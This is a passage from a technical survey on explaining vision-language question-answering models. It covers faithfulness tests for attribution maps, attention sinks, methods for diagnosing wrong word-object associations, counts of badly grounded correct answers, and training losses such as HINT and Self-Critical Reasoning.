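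With all three methods, matches fell for poorly grounded questions, to 26.6%, 16.0% and 8.5%. But someone who used only Grad-CAM would conclude that UpDn almost never relies on the right objects, while someone who used only attention would conclude that it often does.

A high match with the relevant objects makes a method plausible, and doesn't settle which one is faithful. Ying and colleagues tested that with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, also on UpDn. The figures are percentage points of confidence:

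| Method | CLEVR-XAI: sufficiency (lower is better) | CLEVR-XAI: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | GQA: sufficiency | GQA: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.2 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Input gradients | 8.8 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| Leaving out one region | −5.0 | 14.3 | −3.3 | 9.3 |
| Keeping only one region | −5.2 | 22.4 | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 17.1 | 2.9 | 15.3 | 0.0 |

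A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with the top regions alone than with the whole image. The methods that leave out or keep single regions have a built-in advantage in this test because they use the same kind of replacement, but attention did well without that advantage.

Shapley values performed poorly, which surprised Ying and colleagues because in theory they handle overlapping evidence better than any other method in the table. The ranking came from 1,000 sampled combinations of regions, and on GQA, removing the top-ranked regions hardly affected the model. MM-SHAP typically uses fewer than a tenth as many samples, so its scores for individual patches need a deletion test before anyone relies on them.

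### When a plausible map predicts a correct answer

Ying and colleagues tested whether a map that highlights the right object can be trusted without these tests, using about four million predictions by UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI. For each prediction, they had an attribution, a measure of how well it agreed with the annotated objects, and its sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They fitted curves to estimate the chance of a correct answer.

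When the attribution was highly faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if the attribution was also as plausible as possible, and only about 12.5% of the time if it was as implausible as possible. When the attribution was unfaithful, its plausibility was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct. The pattern also appeared with LXMERT and on the other two datasets, though it was weaker in some cases.

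These percentages are the endpoints of fitted curves, and Ying and colleagues caution that the relationship need not be causal. They still help in deciding whether a strange map is a reason to doubt the answer. A map that shows the orange is a reason for doubt if it passes the deletion tests, but not if it fails them.

Average plausibility is a poor way to compare models. In the same data, its correlation with accuracy across models was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. In models with low average plausibility, about half of the least plausible attributions were also in the worst group for faithfulness. The models often answered the questions behind these attributions correctly, presumably using evidence that the attribution had missed.

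### The dispute over attention

Attention did well on UpDn, but researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace argued that year in *Attention is not Explanation* that they do not, partly because very different weights can often produce the same prediction. For example, if two overlapping boxes both show the knife and have nearly the same vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give almost the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) cites research that manipulated the weights without affecting the predictions, and calls attention from text to image an often unfaithful proxy for what a model focuses on.

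Wiegreffe and Pinter answered, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a model may still use its attention weights even if other weights would produce the same answer, since one answer may have several valid explanations. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the weights are a good guide in a particular model. UpDn, which has a single set of weights, is a much more favourable case than large generative models.

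Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied visual attention sinks in *See What You Are Told*. These are visual tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about. In one image, LLaVA-1.5 attended strongly to the same irrelevant tokens for the word "knife" as for the word "cup". Most such tokens lie in the background. When the researchers blocked attention from the text to the sinks, performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it considerably. An attention map would have ranked the sinks near the top, and this test shows that the ranking is wrong.

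Attention sinks have very little content to pass on, so even an attention weight of 0.6 on a sink contributes almost nothing to the output. Relevance maps should be less affected by sinks, because the gradient with respect to such a weight is close to zero.

Attention sinks still occur in current models. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the average attention per visual token. In seven models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. The language model seems to matter more than the vision encoder. Two InternVL models share an encoder, but sinks received 2% of the attention in the one built on Qwen2.5 and 24% in the one built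 on Qwen3.

Language models also have text sinks, tokens such as the marker at the start of the text that absorb attention despite having little meaning. A model computes attention by matching queries with vectors called keys. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of visual sinks point in the same direction as the key of the text sink. Their fix shifts each visual sink's key along that direction to the typical value for the image. Before the fix, the most attended visual token in Qwen3-VL-8B was never on the object in question. Afterward, it was on the object in 47% of cases, and the model gave the same answer as before 99% of the time. The freed attention mostly went back to the text sink, so the fix cleans up the attention map without changing the visual information the model uses.

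Gemma-4 is the exception. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens and cannot reach the text sink from the question, so visual tokens act as sinks instead. These tokens do pass on content, and editing their keys changed 15% of the 12-billion-parameter model's answers, so sinks in this model can't be dismissed as noise.

Vision encoders also have sinks. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) decoded these into words and found them strongly associated with the image's main object, such as "cat" or "person". According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the language model makes little use of the encoder's sinks and has separate ones, which look nearly the same from one image to the next. A rule that removes every unusual token from a map could therefore delete real information about the image.

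### Randomising the model

Another check takes less computation and needs no deletion. It replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. This erases everything the model learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot have depended on that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed checks of this kind and found that some popular methods failed them. Reich and colleagues cite that work when they warn that the technique for computing gradient-based scores must be chosen carefully for each model.

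Some attribution methods multiply a gradient by the input, so a region with a very large vector tends to score highly whatever the model's weights are. LXMERT's region vectors come from a separate detector, so they stay the same when only LXMERT is randomised. If the attribution map stays similar after this randomisation, that is a sign that the input dominates the scores, but the trained model may still have used the highlighted region.

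Passing the check is weak evidence too, because a method can pass by responding to the weights in some way and still rank the regions badly. The check is most useful for discarding a method before spending time on deletion tests.

### Inputs the model has never seen

A more serious objection to deletion tests is that they produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a blank where the knife was or a region whose vector is all zeros. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input.

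Ying and colleagues found that UpDn models with ordinary training on CLEVR-XAI had a sufficiency of 34.7 points, which looks like a bad failure of the attribution. With the same attribution method, sufficiency was −5.3 points for models that had also trained on images with random regions replaced. Much of the 34.7-point loss may therefore have come from the model's unfamiliarity with missing regions, so Ying and colleagues used models trained with replaced regions when they compared attribution methods.

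The remedy replaces the model that somebody wanted to explain with a retrained one. Comprehensiveness fell from 47.6 to 22.5 points, so the new model coped better with losing its top regions and may be using the image differently. For a model that is already in use, making the deletions less strange is more practical. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* limits its tests to the top 10%, 20% and 30% of regions, before large blank areas dominate the result.

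Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, an early study of BLIP, an older question-answering model. They added noise to the whole image, then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time to see which brought back the correct answer. Only vectors in the last few layers helped much. But the outcome depended on the amount of noise, so they had to choose a level at which restoration was neither trivial nor impossible. They also could not tell whether the earlier layers ignored the image or the last layers overrode them.

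### Removing an object's tokens

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) addressed the objection more directly. They replaced visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average token computed from 50,000 images, so the replacement had a normal size and format. For comparison, they also replaced random tokens. If strange input alone disrupted the model, replacing random tokens should disrupt it too.

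The table shows how many initially correct answers became wrong. "Presence" questions have the form "Is there a knife in this image?", and "open" questions are like "What is on the bed?"

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Presence | Open |
|---|---|---|
| The object's own tokens (12.6) | 15% | 33% |
| The object's tokens and their immediate neighbours (33.4) | 51% | 87% |
| Top tokens by integrated gradients (40) | 36% | 50% |
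| Random tokens (40) | 0% | 0% |
| Random tokens (250 of 576) | 0% | 17% |

Replacing more than 40% of the image at random changed none of the presence answers, so the damage from replacing the object must come mainly from the loss of the object. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up input gradients while the input changes gradually from a blank to the real image. Its top 40 tokens affected the model less than 33 tokens chosen only by the object's location, which counts against the method.

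Replacing the neighbouring tokens as well made a large difference, so information about an object seems to spill into the tokens around it. A map with a halo around the knife may therefore be more faithful than a better-looking one with a clean outline. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on three models and concluded that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. But it counted every token that overlapped the object by even one pixel as part of the object, so these tokens may include some of the halo. Removing them hurt the models' ability to locate an object more than their ability to name it.

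Neo and colleagues kept only images in which LLaVA recognised the object but no longer did once noise covered it. This excludes cases where the model guesses an object from its surroundings, such as a knife from the rest of the kitchen, so their figures do not measure how often LLaVA relies on the right object in general.

In a further experiment on the open questions, they left the tokens in place but stopped the final position, where the model predicts its answer, from attending to the object and its neighbours in any layer. Performance fell by only a third, whereas replacing the same tokens had lost 87% of correct answers. Most of the information must have been able to reach the answer through other tokens, and a map of direct attention from the answer to the image would not show this.

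## Finding wrong word-object associations and counting them

Wrong answers are the easiest place to look for a wrong word-object association, because something has certainly failed. Jaunet and colleagues used VisQA to examine one such answer. They asked their small LXMERT whether the knife was in the top part of the photo, and it output "yes" with more than 95% confidence, although the knife was at the bottom.

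They first ruled out that the model had simply given the usual answer. It answered "yes", but "no" was correct here and is correct for 67% of similar questions. Next they found that the detector had missed the knife. That did not explain the "yes", so they examined the heads that connect words with regions. None tied "knife" to a suitable region, and in checking them they found the head that tied it mostly to fruit.

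To find out how much of the error came from the detector, Jaunet and colleagues trained a second model, an "oracle", on objects that people had marked by hand. One of the oracle's heads matched the word "knife" perfectly with the knife. The oracle correctly answered about 80% of GQA questions with rare answers, compared with about 20% for the ordinary model. They then trained a third model on ordinary detector output, starting from the oracle's weights. This model had no box for the knife either, but one of its heads linked "knife" to two boxes showing the handle, and the model correctly answered "no".

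The first and third models received the same faulty boxes, and only the first linked "knife" to the fruit. The missing box made the question harder, but the first model learned that link in training.

A head that associates "knife" with fruit may not have influenced the "yes" answer. VisQA lets the user test this by pruning the head, which makes it spread its attention evenly over everything, and running the model again. In another photograph, the detector had missed a hair dryer in a woman's hand. Asked what the woman was holding, the third model answered "remote-control", which is not among the ten most common answers to that question. Some heads associated "holding" and "woman" with boxes labelled "television" and "knob". When the researchers pruned those heads, the answer changed to "cell phone", so the heads had influenced the original answer.

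Pruning also exposed a fault that had little to do with objects. The third model answered "yes" to "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?", although the image contained no knives. But it correctly answered "no" when asked only about knives or when the two nouns were swapped. Someone who saw only the first answer could easily have blamed a wrong association for "knives". After 19 heads that focused on "both" were pruned, the model answered correctly with the nouns in either order. The same pruning raised accuracy from 62% to 76% across 34 questions containing "and".

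Attention maps are hard to read even for specialists. Six experts used VisQA on six questions each, without seeing the model's answers. In about 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the model would be right, and they did about as well at judging whether it was exploiting biases in the data. Guessing would have given 50%.

### Correct labels, misplaced nouns

Rajabi and Košecká looked at correct outputs instead. They fine-tuned LXMERT to decide whether a sentence about a spatial relation matched a photograph, then drew relevance maps for the two nouns in each of four sentences that LXMERT labelled correctly. For one sentence, both maps highlighted the right objects. For another, the map for "potted plant" was right but the map for "bus" was not. For the remaining two, both maps missed the named objects.

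Some of these correct labels could be due to chance. The task has only two labels, and LXMERT's accuracy was 65.7% on test sentences about concepts absent from its fine-tuning data. If each label was either reliably correct or random, about half of the correct ones would have been correct by chance. The maps also show what each noun was associated with, which can differ from what determined the label, as in the worked case with two regions. The four cases therefore establish that a model can give the correct label while associating nouns with the wrong objects, but not how often this happens.

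Rajabi and Košecká also checked whether the detector's labels included the two nouns in each sentence. Counting synonyms as matches, the labels included both nouns for 30% of the sentences that LXMERT judged correctly and 34% of those it judged wrongly. Missing labels therefore do not explain its errors on this test. This is plausible because LXMERT receives a region's appearance vector and not its label, and the vector of a mislabelled bus may still contain enough information to recognise the bus.

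### Separating the causes

Suppose the "yes" to "Is there a knife?" looks doubtful. It can have at least four causes, which call for different repairs.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses from the question | Replace all regions with an average vector | The answer stays the same |
| The detector missed the knife | Look for a box that contains it, then add the true region by hand | No box contains it, and adding the region changes the answer or its confidence |
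| The model relies on the surroundings | Remove the knife and every box that overlaps it | The answer stays the same, but changes when the whole image is gone |
| The word "knife" is tied to the wrong object | Find the top region in the word's row of the relevance map, remove it, and repeat with a different noun | Removing the region changes the answer about the knife, but not the answer about a fork |

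Causes can occur together, as the second and fourth did in the VisQA case.

**Guessing from the question.** Removing the whole image takes only one extra run, so it is a sensible first test. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, applied it to LXMERT and four similar models. They replaced the image regions with the average vector of their dataset, which looks like normal input but contains no information about the photograph. The models' performance at filling in hidden words in captions fell by up to 25%. Without the image, they did worse than a BERT model trained on the same kind of captions alone, so they had clearly learned to use the image.

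In the reverse test, Frank and colleagues hid the whole caption, and the models' error in predicting the category of a hidden region rose by only 1–10%. LXMERT, the least affected, could evidently work out the category from the neighbouring regions. These results come from captions and from versions of the models pretrained on a different dataset, so they do not show how often the public LXMERT guesses its answers to questions.

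Changing the question can also reveal that the model was guessing. When Jaunet and colleagues asked the GQA question "Is this a mirror or a sofa", the model correctly answered "mirror", which is the right answer to that question in 85% of cases. But when they asked whether there was a mirror in the image, it answered "no".

In *Seeing past words*, Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues (2020) tested whether models were guessing when they answered questions about numbers. They gave models a photograph, a "how many" question and either the right number or a wrong one. Without further training, LXMERT told the two apart with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing, even though its pretraining had included such questions. The researchers also fine-tuned ViLBERT, a similar model, on questions whose answers were even numbers and tested it on questions with odd answers. It preferred the right number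 in only 13–18% of comparisons, far below the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because it had learned that even numbers are right.

When the detector misses an object in a single case, one can add the missing region by hand. *An experimental study of the vision-bottleneck in VQA* (Marza, Antipov and colleagues, 2022) tested the equivalent across the GQA dataset with the UpDn model. UpDn answered 60.24% of the questions correctly with ordinary detector output, 69.21% with the true boxes of the objects needed for each question, and 83.29% when the true class names of those objects also replaced their appearance vectors.

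Better vision accounts for only part of this 23-point gain. The simulated detector supplied only the objects needed for the question, so UpDn did not have to pick them out from the rest of the image. One of those objects is also often the answer. For "What device is to the left of the lamp?", the input included the class "laptop". Adding the class names raised accuracy from 57.06% to 83.62% on open questions, but only from 82.18% to 82.93% on binary questions.

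Marza and colleagues also shifted the true boxes at random by up to half their width and height. This made no difference as long as the vectors still described the right objects. When they also took the vectors from the shifted boxes, accuracy fell to 59.58%, slightly below the accuracy with the ordinary detector.

The detector can also find an object and misname it. Frank and colleagues compared its labels with the nouns people had used for the same objects, and the top label matched in only 38% of cases. Many errors were within a broad category, such as confusing one kind of person with another. Because LXMERT was pretrained on such labels, it may have learned a wrong association even if the detector makes no errors on a given photograph.

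Frank and colleagues also removed only the object that the hidden word referred to, such as the girl in a picture of a tennis player. This harmed the models' predictions much less than removing the whole image. The models could often infer the word from the rest of the scene.

Such a test fails if another box still shows part of the object. The usual measure of overlap divides the area that two boxes share by the area they cover together. Suppose the knife's box has 2,000 pixels and lies inside a table's box of 100,000. The overlap is 2%, so the table would stay in the input with the knife in it. Frank and colleagues instead divided the shared area by the area of the target box, which gives 100% here. They removed every region that scored above 50%. With a lower threshold, removing the object harmed the model's predictions more, so some of the apparent use of context was leftover information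 about the object.

If the orange supports "yes", the model may have linked it to the word "knife", or it may treat fruit on a table as a sign of cutlery in general. Asking about a fork instead helps to tell these apart. If the orange supports "yes" again, the model is responding to the scene rather than to the word "knife". Jaunet and colleagues made a similar comparison when they asked "Is the train blue?" and then "Is the train red?" about the same photograph. One head connected the box of a blue train with "blue" but not with "red", so it responded to the particular word.

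### When generative models have the evidence but don't use it

Generative models have no detector that could miss the knife, so the first thing to check is whether their visual tokens contain the necessary information. They often do. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compared models' answers with what could be read from the image representations inside their language models. On all four tasks tested, the representations supported better answers than the models gave. For recognising art styles, performance would have risen by 33.3% if the models had used all the information in their representations.

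In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied three models on twelve benchmarks. The researchers could read evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the last few layers. When they swapped internal vectors between runs, only vectors from late layers could shift the answer. This may just mean that the models combine their evidence late. A simpler experiment is more worrying. When the researchers blurred the images step by step, a substantial share of the answers did not change at any step and still earned credit on the benchmarks. Those answers cannot have depended on the fine detail that the blur removed.

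Models that reason in writing can also be misled by their own text. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) placed false statements about the image in the reasoning of ten open-weight models, using 3,000 test items. The models often adopted the false statement, even on items they almost always solved without it. They recovered far more often when the contrary evidence was also text. They still attended to the relevant object while making these errors, and steering their attention did not help. An attention map could therefore show the knife clearly even though the answer came from a false sentence. To test for this, one can correct the sentence and see whether the answer changes.

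### Counting badly grounded answers

Diagnosing single cases is slow and does not show how common a fault is. FPVG, the test by Reich and colleagues, gives a count for a whole dataset. It needs three runs of the model per question: one with all regions, one with only the relevant regions and one with only the irrelevant ones. If a(all), a(rel) and a(irr) are the answers, then

FPVG = 1 if a(all) = a(rel) and a(all) ≠ a(irr), and 0 otherwise.

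FPVG₊ is the share of questions that score 1. These questions count as well grounded because the model keeps its answer when given only the relevant regions and changes it when they are removed. All others count as badly grounded. A model can use the right object and still misname it, so the test scores grounding and correctness separately, which gives four categories.

Take the question "What is on the cutting board?", where the right answer is "knife". The relevant regions show the knife and the board.

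| All regions | Relevant only | Irrelevant only | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| knife | knife | bowl | Right, well grounded |
| fork | fork | bowl | Wrong, well grounded |
| knife | knife | knife | Right, badly grounded |
| knife | bread | knife | Right, badly grounded |
| fork | bread | fork | Wrong, badly grounded |

The third and fourth rows are in the same category but suggest different problems. The model did not need the relevant regions in the third row, while in the fourth it needed something outside them, as one would expect if it had associated a word with the wrong object.

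A region is relevant if its overlap with an annotated object, measured in the usual way, is above 50%. It is irrelevant if it covers at most 25% of every annotated object. The remaining regions are neither. On average, 62 of an image's 91 regions were irrelevant.

FPVG cannot score a question if the detector found no relevant region, which reduced the GQA validation set from 132,000 questions to 114,000. FPVG would exclude the VisQA knife question for this reason. The count therefore leaves out the detector's worst failures.

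### How many of LXMERT's correct answers were badly grounded

Reich and Schultz applied FPVG to LXMERT on GQA-CP-large, a rearranged version of GQA. It has one test set with the same answer patterns as the training data and an out-of-distribution test set with different ones. Each figure is a percentage of all questions, averaged over five training runs:

| | Same answer patterns | Different answer patterns |
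|---|---|---|
| Right, well grounded | 20.16 | 17.29 |
| Right, badly grounded | 49.89 | 36.22 |
| Wrong, well grounded | 3.97 | 6.40 |
| Wrong, badly grounded | 25.98 | 40.09 |
| All right answers | 70.05 | 53.51 |

On familiar answer patterns, about 71% of the correct answers were badly grounded (49.89 out of 70.05). On the out-of-distribution test, the share was still 68%. The results were similar on GQA-OOD, which keeps GQA's training set and separates the test questions by how rare their answers are. The share was 67% for common answers and 66% for rare ones.

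Reich and Schultz ran these experiments on a smaller version of LXMERT, which they pretrained from scratch for each dataset, rather than on the public model. It used vectors of 128 numbers instead of 768 and four heads per layer instead of twelve. Its image regions were "symbolic", meaning that each vector contained word embeddings of the object's detected name and attributes, along with its position. To find the knife, this model mostly has to match the word "knife" in the question with the word "knife" in the input. That should be easier than recognising a knife from its appearance, provided the detector named it correctly.

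The high share does not seem peculiar to this version, however. Reich and colleagues had earlier tested OSCAR+, a large pretrained transformer with ordinary visual features, on GQA's validation set. It answered 69.96% of the questions correctly. Its answers to 49.58% of all questions were correct but badly grounded, which is again 71% of the correct answers.

### Does bad grounding mean a shortcut?

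Reich and Schultz define grounding as part of the task, so they argue that a correct answer without it must have come from a shortcut. In their view, a good out-of-distribution test should produce almost no such answers, though they allow for a small share because real tests are never ideal. LXMERT's 36.22% is far more than that, so they conclude that existing tests still reward shortcuts on a large scale.

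The definition is reasonable, but FPVG measures reliance on annotated objects, which may not include all the valid evidence. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the colour of a football player's jersey. If the annotation marks only one of several players wearing the same jersey, the others stay in the irrelevant set. The model then gives the same colour when the marked player is removed, so FPVG classes its answer as badly grounded, even if the model originally relied on that player.

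Small visible parts of an object can have the same effect. A region can show up to a quarter of the knife and still count as irrelevant, but VisQA's third model could answer correctly from the handle alone.

FPVG can also wrongly report bad grounding on binary questions. Suppose a model correctly answers "no" to "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?" because it has found the knife at the bottom. If the knife is removed, "no" is still the sensible answer, so FPVG counts the original answer as badly grounded. The LXMERT data are consistent with this. On familiar answer patterns, 59% of the correct answers to open questions counted as badly grounded. The sizes of the two groups imply a share of about 81% for the remaining questions, which are mostly binary. Binary questions are also easier to guess, so false alarms don't explain the whole difference.

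A method called VLR gives some idea of how many false alarms to expect from FPVG. VLR turns the question into a small program and looks up the answer in a list of detected objects and their properties. The rules that produce its answers have no trained parameters, so it can hardly have learned that fruit on a table means "yes". Yet on GQA's validation set, FPVG classed 57% of VLR's correct answers as badly grounded, compared with 71% of OSCAR+'s. Some of VLR's answers may have been right by luck, but few can have come from learned shortcuts. The 71% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many of OSCAR+'s correct answers came from shortcuts.

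Evidence from the surroundings can also be legitimate. Someone asked whether the sky is clear may reasonably look at the sharp shadows on the ground. Such a rule is a shortcut if it stops working under new conditions, which the out-of-distribution test partly measures. When the answer patterns changed, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 84% to 73% on well-grounded questions and from 66% to 47% on badly grounded ones. The larger drop is good evidence that shortcuts were common among the rules behind the badly grounded answers.

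Even so, most of these shortcuts may not involve a wrong word-object association. In a different rearrangement of GQA, UpDn kept its answer for about 78% of the questions when it saw only the relevant regions, but only 17.5% passed the full test. So it gave the same answer in all three runs for about 60% of the questions, as in the third row of the cutting-board table. Guessing from the question, duplicate evidence and harmless binary answers can produce this pattern. FPVG can also miss wrong associations. If a model confuses the knife with the cutting board, its answer may still pass because both objects are relevant.

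A fourth run with no regions would make the count more useful. If the answer stays the same, the question alone was probably enough to produce it. If the answer changes with no regions but stays the same with only the irrelevant ones, the model relied on something outside the annotated objects, and these cases are worth examining with relevance maps.

### Right answers with wrong evidence in generative models

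Benchmarks increasingly score the evidence along with the answer. In *VISTAQA* (2026), a prediction is fully correct only if the model also marks the right pixels. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) compared annotated pixels with the visual evidence behind each concept a model mentions, including colours, parts, motion and relations. They found that current models often did not base their descriptions on the parts of the image they described.

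*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports that in one test condition, models answered 58.7% of the questions correctly but gave both the right answer and the right evidence for only 9.0%. About 15% of the correct answers therefore had correct evidence. Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how well they named the right evidence. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 69.3% correctly and scored 0.346 out of 1 for evidence, while Qwen3.6-27B answered 73.6% correctly and scored 0.654.

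A model that names the wrong evidence may still have used the right evidence, so these figures do not directly measure which evidence the model relied on. The same study also recorded when each answer appeared. Across the conditions with images, 39.3% of the correct answers came before the model had received the evidence that the question required, so those answers were not based on that evidence.

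The opposite error is to trust a model because it gives the right location. Some reasoning models write the coordinates of objects as they work. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026) replaced these coordinates with random ones. For many open models, performance on perception and spatial tasks hardly changed, so correct coordinates in the reasoning are weak evidence of what produced the answer. Coordinates were more useful for counting and tracking, where it is hard to specify an object in words.

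Other models crop or enlarge parts of the image before they answer. *CodeV* (2025) took the correct answers of such models and checked whether at least one of the crops contained an object that the question asked about. Often none did, and the paper suggests that the models could guess from cues such as the answer options. *FaithEyes* (2026), citing work by Hou and colleagues, reports that only about half of correct answers had at least one useful crop. The other answers may still be grounded, though, since the model can also see the object in the full image.

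*VisualNeedle* (2026) tested whether crops matter by altering them in crowded scenes where models had to search for small details. Replacing the crops with black images lowered accuracy, and blurring them also removed much of the benefit. When the models received random parts of the image instead of the crops they had requested, GPT-5.4 answered 23.67% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 25.67%. Both did better than without any crops but worse than with the requested ones, so they did use the evidence they had selected on these questions. The results may differ from those of *CodeV* because a model needs the crop more when a detail is too small to make out in the full image.

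## Penalising attributions that fall on the wrong regions

If a relevance map shows that LXMERT's "yes" rests on the orange, and deletion tests confirm it, one possible repair is to penalise that reliance during training. For each training question, the software computes an attribution, compares it with the evidence annotations and adds the mismatch to the loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × mismatch(attribution, annotation).

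The weight λ sets how much the evidence loss counts relative to the answer loss. Questions without annotations can contribute to the answer loss, and the trained model needs no annotations.

Training lowers a loss by computing how it changes with each weight. Here the attribution is usually an input gradient, so training has to differentiate a gradient. For example, if a model multiplies an input x by two weights, a and b, its score is abx and its input gradient is ab. If the penalty is (ab)², training needs its derivative with respect to a, which is 2ab². Computing this involves a second derivative of the score, first with respect to x and then with respect to a.

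Computing second derivatives in a large network takes extra time, and extra memory because the software must keep the steps of the first backward pass to differentiate them. Ying and colleagues counted the additional passes through the model that each method required. Input gradients needed one, while methods that remove regions or average several gradients used up to 30. More passes brought little benefit. With averaged gradients, accuracy on CLEVR-XAI was 71.8% with two additional passes and 71.5% with 30. A loss on attention weights needs no additional pass or second derivative, because the model already computes those weights.

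### Shrinking the influence of irrelevant inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised input gradients in small networks that classified images, texts and tables. An annotator marks each input that should not matter with A_d = 1 and leaves the others at 0. For one example, the loss is

L = −log p(right answer) + λ₁ Σ_d [A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

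Here x_d is input number d, pₖ is the probability of answer k, and the last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θᵢ. The middle term grows when a small change in an irrelevant input would change the model's output.

Ross and colleagues decided against also rewarding large gradients on the relevant inputs. Their reasons were that a relevant input should often have a small gradient when the model is far from changing its answer, and that nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

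They tried the penalty on tiny images that two rules classified equally well, one about the four corner pixels and the other about three pixels in the top row. Their network always learned the corner rule. Penalising attributions to the corners made it learn the other rule instead. This required annotations for about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them. In another experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, accuracy was 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Adding the penalty overcame this problem.

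Ross and colleagues also suggest a procedure for cases without annotations. They train one network, then train a second with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first relied on most. An expert can then choose between the rules the two networks learned. On the tiny images, the second network learned the top-row rule.

In visual question answering, a model can avoid this penalty by answering from the question alone, because its gradient is then zero on every region.

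### Ranking regions as people do

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues designed a loss that also pushes the model toward the relevant regions. They call it HINT, for "Human Importance-aware Network Tuning", and presented it in *Taking a HINT* (2019). It uses the human attention maps of VQA-HAT. Each region k gets a human score

sₖ = E_in / (E_in + E_out),

where E_in is the average attention inside the region's box and E_out the average outside it. A region that people uncovered no more than the rest of the image scores 0.5.

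The model's sensitivity to a region is the gradient of the right answer's score, summed over all the numbers in the region's vector. HINT uses the right answer even when the model prefers another one, because it is unclear what the correct evidence for a wrong answer would be. Human scores lie between 0 and 1 while sensitivities have no fixed range, so HINT compares only the order of the regions. It finds every pair that the model ranks differently from people and adds up the differences in sensitivity:

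L_HINT = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| over all misranked pairs (r′, r),

where α is the sensitivity. The answer loss is added with a weight of its own.

Suppose the question is "What is on the cutting board?" and the right answer is "knife".

| Region | Human score | Sensitivity of "knife" |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cutting board | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Orange | 0.1 | 0.2 |

People rank the knife above the board, but the model does the opposite, which adds 0.3 to the loss. The knife and the orange are also in the wrong order, which adds 0.1. The board and the orange are in the right order and add nothing, so the total is 0.4. A training step would raise the sensitivity to the knife and lower the sensitivity to the board and the orange. The push on the knife is twice as strong as the push on either of the others because the knife is in both misranked pairs. The loss becomes zero once the order is right,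 even if the sensitivities are as close as 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10.

With attention maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights, accuracy barely changed, at 39.4%. They attribute this to later layers, which can still ignore the regions the model attends to. They also compared gradients and attention with the effect of hiding each region, and found rank correlations of 0.48 for gradients and 0.10 for attention. This conflicts with the deletion tests by Ying and colleagues, in which UpDn's attention did better than its input gradients, so whether gradients are the better measure may depend on how the model was trained.

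Agreement with human attention hardly improved. On test questions, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores rose from 0.007 to 0.06, a very small change to account for a seven-point gain in accuracy.

### Wrong answers that use the right region

A model can rely on the right region and still give the wrong answer. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives an example in which UpDn answered "hot dog" to "What is the man eating?" although it was focusing on a banana. Hot dogs were much more common in the training data. HINT uses only the right answer's sensitivities, so it doesn't directly reduce the banana's support for "hot dog".

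Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) has two losses. The first replaces the full human ranking with a set I of regions, usually six, that probably includes the important one. If S(a, i) is the sensitivity of answer a to region i, and a* is the right answer, then

L_infl = min over i in I of Σ max(S(a*, j) − S(a*, i), 0), summed over all regions j outside I.

For each region in the set, this adds up how far the outside regions exceed it. The region with the smallest total becomes the key region i*, and its total is the loss. The second loss concerns the wrong answers that the model currently prefers to the right one (at most five, forming the set B):

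L_crit = Σ w(a) [S(a, i*) − S(a*, i*)], summed over all answers a in B.

The weight w(a) is smaller for answers close in meaning to the right one, such as "cattle" for "cow". This loss can become negative, so training keeps increasing the key region's support for the right answer relative to a wrong one, even after the right answer has more support. A wrong answer stops contributing to the loss when the model no longer ranks it above the right one.

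In the cutting-board case, the result depends on which regions are in the set. If the set contains only the knife, the board exceeds the knife by 0.3 and the orange exceeds it by 0.1, so the first loss is 0.4, as with HINT. If the set also contains the board, no region outside it exceeds the board, so the first loss is zero. The board then becomes the key region, although people considered the knife far more important.

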